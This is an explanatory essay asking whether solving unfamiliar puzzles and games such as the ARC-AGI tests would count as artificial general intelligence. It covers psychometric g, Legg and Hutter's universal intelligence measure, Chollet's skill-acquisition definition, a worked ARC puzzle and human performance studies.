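# Would solving new puzzles and games count as artificial general intelligence?

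## What does it mean to define AGI by a puzzle test?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with the breadth of ability that people have. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, credits Astra with meaningful progress in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but denies that a near-perfect score proves AGI.

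Some researchers propose to recognise AGI by giving a system puzzles or games that it has never seen. Such a test is attractive because people often talk about AGI without agreeing on what it means. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that declaring victory without a definition "muddies the waters", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* (2026). A test would at least give the two sides a number to argue about, though it is less clear whether it could also give them a definition.

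### The basic terms

The term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces it to researchers who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as playing chess, at which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Definitions still differ. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, while ARC Prize defines it as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

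A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon people care about but don't observe directly. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

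Developers who can see a benchmark's tasks can prepare a model for them, so benchmark makers often keep some tasks back as a held-out set. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, lists 135 games, of which the foundation published 25. Another 55 are semi-private, and the foundation uses them to test companies' models through the companies' own interfaces, at a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and never pass through such an interface.

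A harness is the software around a model that presents the task, passes on the model's moves, and stores any notes or past reasoning the model can look back on. The choice of harness can matter a great deal in a long game, which is why Astra has two headline scores on the semi-private games. It scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

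A modality is the form in which a task is presented, such as text, still images, video or sound. The same puzzle can be presented in several modalities. For example, a person sees the early ARC-AGI puzzles as coloured squares, while a language model can receive them as rows of numbers.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished between crystallised and fluid intelligence. Crystallised intelligence is the ability to use knowledge gained through education and experience, while fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through new problems that such knowledge does not solve. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* summarises Cattell's view that fluid intelligence levels off in young adulthood and later declines, while crystallised intelligence can keep growing well into adulthood. *Exploring Neural Signal Complexity as a Potential Link between Creative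 Thinking, Intelligence, and Cognitive Control* tested fluid intelligence by asking people to judge how a sequence of geometric drawings should continue, or to work out who is smaller if Frank is bigger than Hans. It tested crystallised intelligence with questions on natural science, the humanities and social studies.

It is easy to mistake a language model's knowledge for fluid intelligence, because the model has absorbed far more text than any person could read. Mitchell objects to giving models the SAT or the bar exam because such exams cannot distinguish a model that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. The ARC-AGI tests are designed to measure fluid intelligence and rely as little as possible on language and factual knowledge.

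### Puzzles and games

In these tests, a puzzle is a self-contained problem with a checkable answer and a rule that the solver has to find. In ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape, or to mirror a pattern across a line. This definition excludes crossword clues, which depend on what the solver already knows; essay questions, which have no single answer to check against; and long multiplication, because the solver learned the rule at school.

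A game is a puzzle that unfolds through actions. In ARC-AGI-3, the player looks at a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player knows which actions are available but is given no rules or goal. The player has to gather evidence by acting, rather than having it all from the start as in a static puzzle, so what they learn depends on what they try. They use some moves for exploration, to find out how the game works and what counts as winning, and others for execution, to carry out a plan. The ARC-AGI-3 score covers both because it counts every move.

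A test of this kind needs a game that is new to the player, so chess and Go would be poor choices. Their rules are public, and a system can practise them millions of times before anyone tests it. ARC Prize's preview page *ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar criticism of the old Atari video games, on which AI systems did well without being able to generalise. It still favours games because they combine clear rules, goals and feedback with a need for complex planning and learning.

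### Three claims about the test

People who argue about such tests often run together three different claims:

- The definition claim: passing the test is what AGI means.
- The evidence claim: passing is a strong reason to believe that a system is AGI.
- The necessity claim: any AGI would pass, so failing shows that AGI is absent.

Simple addition shows how these claims differ. Any system with the breadth of human ability could add 47 and 38, so being able to do this is necessary for AGI. But a pocket calculator can do it too, and nobody thinks general intelligence means being able to add two numbers. Getting the sum right is hardly even evidence of AGI, since so many devices that can do it can do nothing else.

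The definition claim has a long history in psychology. Witmer (1922), in *Intelligence*, called intelligence "the ability to solve a new problem". A year later Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". Witmer's definition names an ability, so a reader can accept it while doubting that any particular test measures that ability. Boring instead gave an operational definition, one that defines a thing by the measurement that detects it.

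The general doctrine, operationalism, came from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations for measuring it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman concluded that length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are strictly two concepts, and that scientists may use one word for both only because the two methods agree wherever both apply. On that view, skill at puzzles in text and skill at puzzles in sound would count as separate abilities until someone showed that the measurements agree.

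Operational definitions are precise, but if the measurement defines the concept, the measurement is valid by convention and no one can usefully question its validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with stressing this drawback. If "AGI" simply meant a score of 99% on ARC-AGI-3, the September dispute would only be about which harness to use, and no failure of Astra's outside the test could count against calling it AGI. Hardly anyone is willing to accept that. Neither Boring nor ARC-AGI's creator, Chollet, did. Boring's article calls its own definition narrow, offers it as a starting point for research, and mentions competent army surgeons who had rated low in the tests. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that passing "does not equate to achieving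 AGI".

The evidence claim is weaker and more interesting, and a little probability theory makes it exact. Write the odds that a system is AGI as the chance that it is, divided by the chance that it is not. Then Bayes' rule gives

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass, if AGI) / P(pass, if not AGI)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer is 10% confident that a system is AGI and thinks an AGI would pass the test 95% of the time. If systems that are not AGI pass only 5% of the time, the fraction is 95/5, or 19, and a pass raises the observer's confidence to about 68%. If they pass half the time, the fraction is 1.9 and a pass raises it to only about 17%. Most of the argument about puzzle tests is therefore about the bottom of the fraction, or how easily a system without general intelligence can pass.

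Chollet noted in the same 2024 article that basic brute enumeration, in which a program tries large numbers of candidate rules, could already score up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years earlier. A score below that level was therefore poor evidence of any sort of intelligence. ARC Prize's view that Astra is real progress but still falls short of AGI is a modest claim about what a score is evidence of.

ARC Prize has relied most on the claim that solving the test is necessary for AGI. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading AI systems scored 0.26%. The next month, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented records of people solving the games and declared, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In September, ARC Prize still held that a future AGI should be able to solve the test, even with the plainer harness on which Astra scored 62.7%.

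Someone can consistently treat a low score as proof that a system is not AGI without treating a high score as proof that it is. Even if every AGI would pass the test, other systems might pass too, just as a calculator can do arithmetic without being AGI. But anyone who claims only that passing is necessary for AGI must accept that no score, however high, could show that a system is AGI.

The necessity claim also has a weakness, because capable solvers can fail for many reasons. ARC Prize describes the games as fully solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people from a panel of around ten finished each one. Only 2 of the 14 people who tried the public game bp35 solved it, which doesn't show that the other 12 lack general intelligence. Some probably ran out of time or patience. A blind person could not play any of the games in their visual form, however well they could reason. One failure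 is therefore weak evidence that a solver lacks general intelligence. A score below 1% across dozens of games that members of the public can finish is much stronger evidence, though someone still has to check that the system could take in the grid and enter its moves.

### From the test to the ability

If a puzzle test does not define AGI, its value depends on whether it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists call this construct validity. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) say the question arises whenever someone treats a test as a measure of a quality that has no accepted operational definition. Hunger is one of their examples. An experimenter can define it as the time since an animal last ate, which is enough for some purposes. But a theorist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will reject this definition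 because it ignores how much energy the animal has used since then.

Their account also offers some encouragement to people who believe in tests. The idea of temperature began with how hot things feel, and at first the only reason to trust the mercury thermometer was that it roughly agreed with touch. But its readings were more regular than people's sensations. Different observers got the same result, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands with heat. By then scientists trusted the thermometer over touch. People might likewise come to trust a puzzle test over their hunches about which machines are intelligent. For that, its scores would have to fit with much of what else researchers know about the same machines, which they can so far only hope will happen.

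AI researchers have not been thorough about checking whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, a property called construct validity. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of it, and among the articles that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a contested definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard checks from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks: whether results agree across tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and diverge across tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). It cites earlier work in which models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability, which suggests that some of those benchmarks partly measure capability rather than safety.

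Boring took test scores seriously because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a score is evidence of abilities that the test didn't measure. But psychologists established that pattern in people. As Mitchell points out in Scientific American, a machine may get a human's score and still be unable to do the other things that a human with that score could do. Researchers have to study AI systems themselves to find out whether their high scores go along with broad ability.

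ARC-AGI-3 also covers only a narrow range of the puzzles people can work on. Its games are silent grids in 16 colours, with fixed mechanics and definite ways to win. A natural improvement would be a broader test, which a system would pass if it could solve new puzzles and games as well as people do, in text, images, video or sound, on tasks its developers had never seen. Anyone who defines AGI as passing this test makes such a system AGI by definition, but then has to show that the definition fits the rest of what people mean by general intelligence. Anyone who doesn't define AGI this way still has to decide whether the system would be generally intelligent.

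## Why might puzzles and games measure general intelligence?

Two older arguments link puzzles and games to general intelligence. One comes from a century of testing people, and the other from a mathematical definition of intelligence meant to apply to any machine.

### The argument from human testing

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Marks in classics, for example, had a correlation of 0.63 with marks in music. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.) Spearman attributed this pattern to a common factor, g, for general intelligence. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many populations and kinds of test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall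 of G in AGI*, notes that a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores and strongly predicts how they do at school and at work.

The argument for puzzle tests then runs as follows:

1. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.
2. Abstract puzzles are among the tests that best predict the rest.
3. So a person's score on abstract puzzles is good evidence of their general ability.
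4. What holds for people here also holds for machines.
5. So a machine's score on abstract puzzles is good evidence of its general ability.

The first premise is about as well established as anything in psychology. The second draws heavily on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test from the 1930s. *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning* describes the advanced version, in which each item is a three-by-three grid of patterns with the bottom-right one missing. The solver picks the missing pattern from eight options.

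Suppose the top row of a matrix puzzle shows one, two and three circles, the middle row shows one, two and three squares, and the bottom row shows one triangle, two triangles and a gap. The answer is three triangles. A harder puzzle might also require every row and column to have one black, one striped and one white cell, so the solver has to work out the shading too. The solver needs no schooling beyond counting to three. Yet scores on these matrices correlate at around 0.80 with g, which makes them one of its best single indicators.

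Vocabulary tests are good indicators of g too. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* found a correlation of 0.73 between clinical patients' scores on Raven's matrices and on a vocabulary test, although the first test requires people to work out rules within a time limit and the second only requires them to know words. This raises a problem for premise 4. If whatever predicts general ability in people also predicted it in machines, an electronic dictionary's large vocabulary would be good evidence that it is intelligent. Defenders of puzzle tests need a reason to think that puzzle scores indicate general ability in machines when vocabulary scores don't.

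Psychologists disagree about why the scores correlate. Spearman came to think of g as a kind of mental energy that powers every task. Godfrey Thomson replied that the correlations could arise without any general ability. If the mind consists of a great many small processes, and each test draws on a large sample of them, any two tests will share some processes and their scores will correlate. An employer can use the test to choose between applicants without settling this disagreement, because the score predicts performance either way. But the prediction carries over to a machine only if the machine has whatever produces the correlations in people, so someone testing a machine needs to know what that is.

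### Is there a general factor in AI models?

Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test taker has more than a set of tricks for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for humans, and even for apes, but not for computers. A program could contain separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, and might then earn a respectable IQ score while being almost useless at anything else.

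Such a program is possible, but real AI systems may not be like that. To find out, researchers have treated AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They look for the weighted average of benchmark scores that captures the most variance between models. With five benchmarks, it would capture about a fifth of the variance if they were unrelated and all of it if they were interchangeable.

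Studies find that a single factor accounts for more of the variance in language models' scores than in people's. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose results Krakauer summarises, examined 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, though its data are also consistent with up to three factors. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one factor accounted for 90%.

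Part of that 90% arises because later models are better than early ones at everything. This makes scores on any two benchmarks correlate, much as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each model's score with the score predicted by its release date. The factor's share fell to 77%, which is still high.

Another part may come from model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is effectively a stand-in for a model's number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The factor can still be informative, since larger models are often better at a wide range of tasks. But a high score is then a sign of broad ability only if it comes from whatever makes larger models better in general, rather than from practice on that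 kind of test.

The factor may also be weakening. On four of the benchmarks, Krakauer found that its share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024 onward, when developers began to specialise in models that reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to confirm a decline, and scores bunched near the top of an old benchmark would weaken the correlations by themselves. When Krakauer added the newer models to the older ones in order of release, the share stayed above 90% throughout.

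I would put more weight on what these numbers leave out.

None of Krakauer's five core benchmarks tests unfamiliar puzzles, so the 90% is evidence for a machine version of premise 1 but not of premise 2. A common factor also reflects only how models differ from one another. If no model could learn a new game, every model would score zero on a test of new games, and the factor would look as strong as before. Premise 4 is therefore half supported at best. AI models that do well on one exam tend to do well on others, but these studies don't show that puzzles are a good guide to the rest, or that any model has the breadth of a person.

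### The argument from universal intelligence

Another limitation of Raven's matrices, and of most intelligence tests, is that they consist of one-off problems, so they don't directly measure how fast someone learns from feedback. Legg and Hutter see more promise in dynamic tests, in which the test-taker attempts a series of problems and adapts after each one. These tests are expensive when a psychologist has to run them, but a computer program can do that instead, and the test is then more or less a game.

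Their theory supports a second argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. Any goal, together with its environment, can take the form of a game with observations, actions and a score.
3. So an agent's average score over all such games, suitably weighted, measures its intelligence.
4. A sample of games that people can actually run gives a fair estimate of that average.
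5. So a sample of games can measure intelligence.

Legg and Hutter distilled the first premise from dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. It leaves out any intelligence that a system never uses to pursue a goal, but they reply that nobody could observe such intelligence. The second premise is easy to accept for chess. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, extend it to writing an award-winning novel. That is true in principle, but someone would have to write a program that scores novels, which may be as hard as writing a good novel.

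The third premise takes the form of an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ (mu) is an environment. Given everything that has happened so far, it fixes the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- Σ means that the terms are added up over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
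- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

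There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is a test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. The answer 10 is right only because the simpler rule counts as the right one. The same is true of the missing triangles in the matrix item, and of any puzzle that asks the solver to infer a rule from a few examples.

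*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

### A toy case

Suppose that only two environments exist. In the first, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each turn and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from the previous one. The second is chess. The first takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 6, though these numbers are invented. The two agents are Deep Blue, which can only play chess, and a simple learning program that soon masters the first game but plays chess poorly.

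| Environment | Weight | Deep Blue's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or down (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chess (6 bits) | 1/64 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.016 | 0.114 |

The learner's score is about seven times Deep Blue's. Legg and Hutter want this result because they regard Deep Blue as too narrow to have general intelligence.

But the result depends on the reference machine. Suppose its programming language had a built-in command for chess, so that chess took only 3 bits and the up-or-down game took 6. The weights would swap, and Deep Blue would outscore the other agent by 0.125 to 0.027, even though neither agent had changed.

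Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that without some restriction on the machine, the problem can be as bad as possible. They constructed reference machines that put most of the weight on an environment where any departure from a chosen strategy means zero reward forever. The chosen strategy then scores close to the maximum, even if it is to do nothing. On another machine, an agent called AIXI, the most intelligent possible agent by the original measure, scores close to zero. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural but report that an attempt to identify a natural one failed.

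Even a less contrived choice of reference machine matters a great deal. According to Legg and Veness, a very simple machine gives most weight to small abstract problems like those in IQ tests. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in would give more weight to problems like those in the real world. So someone who cites universal intelligence in favour of abstract puzzles has already chosen a reference machine that favours them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related objection that environments of up to 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex.

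The other well-known problem is that nobody can calculate the score. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can find K for every environment, because that would require knowing which of the shorter candidate programs ever finish running. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, but statisticians can only check for some patterns. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. The same reasoning counts against defining AGI as passing any fixed set of puzzles.

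### From the formula to real games

Applying the theory in practice depends on the fourth premise, that a manageable sample of environments is good enough. Legg and Veness sampled environments by generating random programs in a tiny language with eight basic symbols, discarded those that ran too long, and averaged each agent's reward over the rest. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed sampling games instead. Games have clear rules and a natural score, and together they draw on a wide range of human skills. Beginners can make some progress at them, and experts can make much more.

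Their proposal changes the Legg–Hutter measure in several ways:

- A game's complexity is the length of its description in a chosen language plus the logarithm of the time it takes to run. Unlike K, a computer can calculate this.
- The agent has a limited amount of time. It can spend some of it learning, when its score doesn't count, and decides for itself when to switch to the phase that does count. An agent can therefore explore without losing points.
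- The tester draws games at random, with simpler games more likely to come up, and averages the results. The estimate improves with every game, so the tester can stop at any time.

Even if most random games are trivial or impossible, Schaul and colleagues argue that the interesting ones will decide how agents rank, because every agent will fail the impossible games and every minimally intelligent agent will learn the trivial ones. This is a good argument for ranking agents, but it helps less with setting a pass mark for AGI, because the average score also depends on how many games are trivial or impossible. The tester would have to correct for that, as Schaul and colleagues suggest, or compare the agents with people who played the same games.

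They concede more to the objection that a games test might measure only a narrow part of intelligence. How narrow the test is depends on the language used to describe the games. One existing language leans towards board games and takes two pages to define noughts and crosses. Another, designed for board games, takes six lines. A third can describe only games that resemble Pac-Man. Choosing a language therefore raises the same problem as choosing a reference machine, but in a milder form, because people can look at the games and argue about whether they are varied enough, which is hard to do with a universal Turing machine. A later proposal would draw on all human games.

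### What general game playing contests tested

In 2011, most AI game contests used a single game, such as Othello, Pac-Man, Super Mario Bros or a car race. Researchers could study the game for months and build their program around it. The Stanford General Game Playing Competition instead tested programs on several games that were new to them, so they couldn't rely on openings or tactics their programmers had prepared for a particular game.

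However, it received a complete description of each game's rules. Schaul and colleagues observe that this favours reasoning over learning, since a program can search through possible moves without discovering how the game works. The contest's game-description language also limited it to games with no hidden information and a finite number of positions. Success in the contest would be evidence of flexible planning, but not of the ability to work out an unfamiliar situation from scratch. Few teams took part, so the contest is also weak evidence of what AI methods of the time could do.

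For video games, Schaul and colleagues suggested starting from a game that already had a contest. Organisers could break Super Mario Bros into parts, such as what happens when Mario touches an enemy, how high he can jump and what each power-up does, and recombine them into new games. A program that had only memorised how to play the original would do badly on many of the variants. Schaul and colleagues also cite some early evidence that one program could learn different games. In a 2009 experiment, a practical approximation of AIXI learned to play noughts and crosses, a version of Pac-Man and several maze tasks reasonably well without being rewritten for each, though all of these games were simple.

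### The lesson of chess and Go

Researchers once expected that a program able to play chess well would have to embody insights useful for many other problems. They were disappointed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov using fast search and a large store of chess knowledge, and most commentators concluded that chess doesn't require intelligence after all. Schaul and colleagues see this as moving the goalposts, and they have a point, since people had treated chess as a sign of intelligence until a machine won. But there was also a good reason to revise the view. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

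Go seemed a better candidate, because fast search alone did not get programs far. In 2011 Schaul and colleagues wrote that computers were nowhere near the best human players at Go, and that a program strong at both Go and poker would arguably be more generally intelligent than anything that existed then. A few years later AlphaGo surpassed the best human players, but *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) classes it as narrow AI because it had shown its strength only in board games.

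Both games are very hard for people, and a person who masters one has usually shown an ability to learn that would help them with other tasks. A machine can master the game without this ability, because its developers know the game in advance and can do much of the adapting themselves. Its mastery is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. McPherson concludes that testers should use a set of tasks that neither the system nor its developers know beforehand. Chollet goes further and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by the skills it already has.

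## How does a test of unfamiliar puzzles work?

Chollet set out this definition in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which also introduced the first ARC puzzles. AI researchers had mostly judged systems by their skill at particular tasks. Chollet objected that developers can raise a system's skill at almost any task without making it more intelligent.

A program can become good at a game through prior knowledge built in by its developers or through experience. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a programmer can store the best move for each one. The program will then never lose, although all the intelligence was the programmer's. AlphaGo got most of its experience by playing itself, in far more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

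### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet therefore looks at how well a system copes with situations that its developers did not prepare it for, and distinguishes several degrees:

- No generalisation: the noughts-and-crosses program never meets a position that its programmer had not already dealt with.
- Local generalisation: a program trained on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs can label new photographs of cats and dogs.
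- Broad generalisation: a household robot can walk into a kitchen it has never seen and make coffee, whatever it finds there.
- Extreme generalisation: a system can take on tasks that have only abstract similarities to anything it has done before. Humans can do this to some extent.

Chollet, like McPherson, wants test tasks to be new to a program's developers as well as to the program. A chess position may be new to a program but familiar to the grandmaster who advised its programmers, in which case the program may be relying on the grandmaster's ability to generalise.

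### The formula

ARC Prize quotes Chollet's definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Roughly, a system gets credit for the skill it reaches and for how far it had to generalise, divided by what it had to work with:

I = average over T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

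- T is a task. The average runs over the scope, meaning all the tasks the tester cares about.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill the system has to reach at the task, and ω (omega) is how much the tester values reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, or course of practice. The sum covers every curriculum that gets the system to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of each.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, or the share of the solution that the practice doesn't reveal.
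- P stands for priors, or the share of the solution that the system has before it starts.
- E is experience, or the relevant information that the system receives in practice and doesn't already have, also as a share of the solution.

The shares are based on the same idea of complexity that Legg and Hutter used. H(Sol) is the length in bits of the shortest program that solves the task. H(Sol | TrainSol) is the number of bits still needed to specify that program when the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice material is already known. Generalisation difficulty is H(Sol | TrainSol) divided by H(Sol). Chollet's formula uses a stricter version that also treats everything the system started with as known.

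Suppose three systems can eventually solve every level of a new tile-sliding game, and the shortest program that can do this is 100 bits long. Half of those bits concern tricks that never come up in the practice levels. The first system, a quick learner, starts with 10 relevant bits and gets another 40 from playing each practice level once. The second, a slow learner, also starts with 10, but it forgets so much that it has to replay the levels until it has received 190 bits, most of them repeats. The third has the whole solution built in.

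| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Built-in solution | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark would give all three a perfect score. By Chollet's measure, the quick learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one at this game, and the third system shows no intelligence. These results use the stricter version of GD. With the simpler one, the third system would have a GD of 0.5 and would score higher than the slow learner. Legg and Hutter's measure would rank the third system first, because it earns rewards from the first move and their formula doesn't account for where an ability came from.

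### What nobody can calculate

The formula has some of the same problems as universal intelligence. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that Chollet's shares depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the same ratio is 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost 1. The task now seems to require almost as much generalisation as possible, though neither the task nor the practice has changed.

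That language is contrived, and Gurevich grants that a tester could in principle pick a sensible one and use it throughout. But H, like K in Legg and Hutter's formula, can't be calculated in general, and no program can even always estimate it to within a fixed number of bits. Testers can find upper limits, for example by compressing a file, but upper limits on a fraction's numerator and denominator don't limit the fraction itself.

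There are practical obstacles too. A tester would need the shortest solution to each task, a full description of the system before it began learning, and a record of everything it learned from. Companies rarely publish all their training data, and a full description of a person would have to include whatever people inherit through evolution.

Gurevich concludes that the mathematics serves as inspiration for Chollet's approach, which doesn't really rest on it. That seems right, but the informal idea still holds without the mathematics. Two people who pass the same exam, one after a week's study and the other after a year's, have shown different abilities. Gurevich doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon the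 definition is supposed to correspond to.

### How the puzzles approximate the definition

If testers can't measure priors and experience, they can at least try to limit them. The ARC puzzles do this through their format, which *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Each task has at least two example pairs, and usually about three. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has two attempts to produce the output for each test grid, although the 2019 paper allowed three.

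Each task gives only a few examples, which limits a solver's experience with its rule. Every task follows a different rule, so solvers can't practise it beforehand, and the hidden tasks are meant to be new to developers too. Solvers also have to build the whole answer, including its height and width. Guessing is therefore much less likely to work than on Raven's matrices, where a guess has a one in eight chance of being right, because even a three-by-three grid can be coloured in a billion ways.

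To limit the role of priors, Chollet allowed the puzzles to rely only on core knowledge, the basic notions that infants are thought to have or that children acquire early, typically before the age of four. The ARC puzzles draw on these:

- Objects hold together and persist, even when something covers part of them.
- Some things act as if they had a goal.
- Things can be counted, compared and added in small numbers.
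- Shapes can be symmetrical, connected, or inside one another.

Psychologists have suggested that people may also have a core system for social partners, which coloured grids can hardly test. The restriction covers only the knowledge the puzzles require, so a solver can still use other knowledge. A language model knows much more than a four-year-old, and some of that knowledge, such as programming, could help it solve the grids.

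ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks: 400 easy public ones to teach the format, 400 harder public ones for developers to check their progress, and two hidden sets of 100 each.

### A worked puzzle

This invented puzzle has the ARC format, with R, B and G for red, blue and green cells and dots for black ones.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

R R . .              R . . .              . . . . R
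R . . B   →  R B     . . B B   →  B R     B B . . .   →  ?
. . . .              . . B B              . . G G G
. . . .              . . . .              . . G G G
```

The solver might start by noticing that the output is a single row with one cell for each coloured object. The solver then has to work out what determines the order of the cells. In the first example, red comes before blue, which could be because the red object is further left, higher up, or bigger, or because red always comes first.

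In the second example the red object is again further left and higher up, but now blue comes first. This rules out every explanation except size. The blue object has four cells and the red one has one, so the rule is to list the colours from the largest object to the smallest.

In the test grid, green has six cells, blue two and red one, so the answer is a row of three cells coloured green, blue and red, in that order. Neither example's answer had three cells or any green, so a solver must have understood the rule rather than only learned to choose between "red, blue" and "blue, red". Solving the puzzle takes no knowledge beyond how to recognise objects and compare their sizes.

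### How well people do on ARC-AGI-1

For years there was little evidence on how hard the puzzles were for people. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, but that sample is too small to be representative.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study of the 800 public tasks. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and usually gave each person five tasks with three attempts at each. On average, people solved 76.2% of the easier tasks and 64.2% of the harder ones, or 60.2% of the harder ones with only two attempts.

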